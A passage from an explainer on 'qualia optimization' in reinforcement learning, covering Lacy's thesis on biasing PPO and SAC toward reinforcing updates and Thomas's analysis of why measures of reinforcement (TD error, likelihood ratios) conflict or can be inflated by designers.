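Derek Lacy's honours thesis, *Qualia Optimization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), applied the idea to larger problems. Lacy proposed ways of adding a reinforcement bias to two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, and measured the resulting trade-offs on MuJoCo's simulated bodies and on Atari games. PPO needs a different score from the one above because it collects many steps of experience before each update. On most steps the policy doesn't change and L is exactly 1, so a step-by-step score would reflect only the last action before each update. Lacy explores counting every action since the previous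 update instead. In slides about the thesis, Thomas concludes that a reinforcement bias is sometimes possible with little loss of performance.

### Why reinforcement is hard to define

Different measures of reinforcement can give conflicting results for the same agent. In the grid world without a constant, Thomas found that the average TD error soon became positive and that most updates in most episodes were reinforcing. Yet the average likelihood ratio was below 1 in every episode, because inhibiting updates were rarer but stronger. The first two results suggest that the agent's experience was good overall, but the third suggests that it was bad.

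It is also unclear how to apply the ratio to agents in general. To tell whether an action has become more likely in the same situation, we have to restore the situation but keep what the agent has learned. This is easy if the memory has a separate set of policy parameters. But an agent's memory may also hold its beliefs about things it can't see, or a plan it is halfway through. If the agent learns that a corridor is blocked and turns round, its old action has become less likely because its beliefs have changed, not necessarily because anything inhibited the action. Thomas found no general way to separate the two kinds of change and limits the definition to algorithms where the division is clear.

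The version that adds up the ratios has a simpler flaw, which is that a step with no learning still contributes 1. A robot that takes 14 steps to cross the grid therefore scores about 14, while one that takes the shortest route scores about 8. Averaging the ratios within each episode avoids this.

Neither version prevents designers from raising *q* with changes that don't help the agent. Suppose that after every step the program raises the probability of the action just taken from 0.5 to 1, then changes it back one step later, when the robot is in a different state. The robot never acts on the altered probability, so it behaves as before, but every ratio is 2. Thomas also considers a score that includes earlier actions from the same episode. That score would count the reversal as a ratio of 0.5, but 2 and 0.5 still average more than 1. Adding the logarithms of the ratios would make the two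 changes cancel if they had equal weight.

The objection about dopamine also applies here. If dopamine causes reinforcement without pleasure, reinforcement may not be a sign of pleasure. Thomas replies that it may still be a useful stand-in until somebody finds a better measure. Another reply is that an agent's actions might include changes to its own memory, in which case dopamine may not reinforce everything the agent does. This second reply seems weak, because the proposed ratios measure only outward actions, which dopamine does seem to reinforce.

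Finally, the ratio has the same problem as the TD error once learning is complete. A policy that no longer changes has a ratio of 1 at every step, which counts as neither good nor bad. Thomas suggests that an interface could keep the agent learning by slowly changing what its actions do. For the parcel robot, this might mean gradually swapping the controls for left and right. The robot would always have something new to reinforce, but it would also keep taking wrong turns that delay deliveries.
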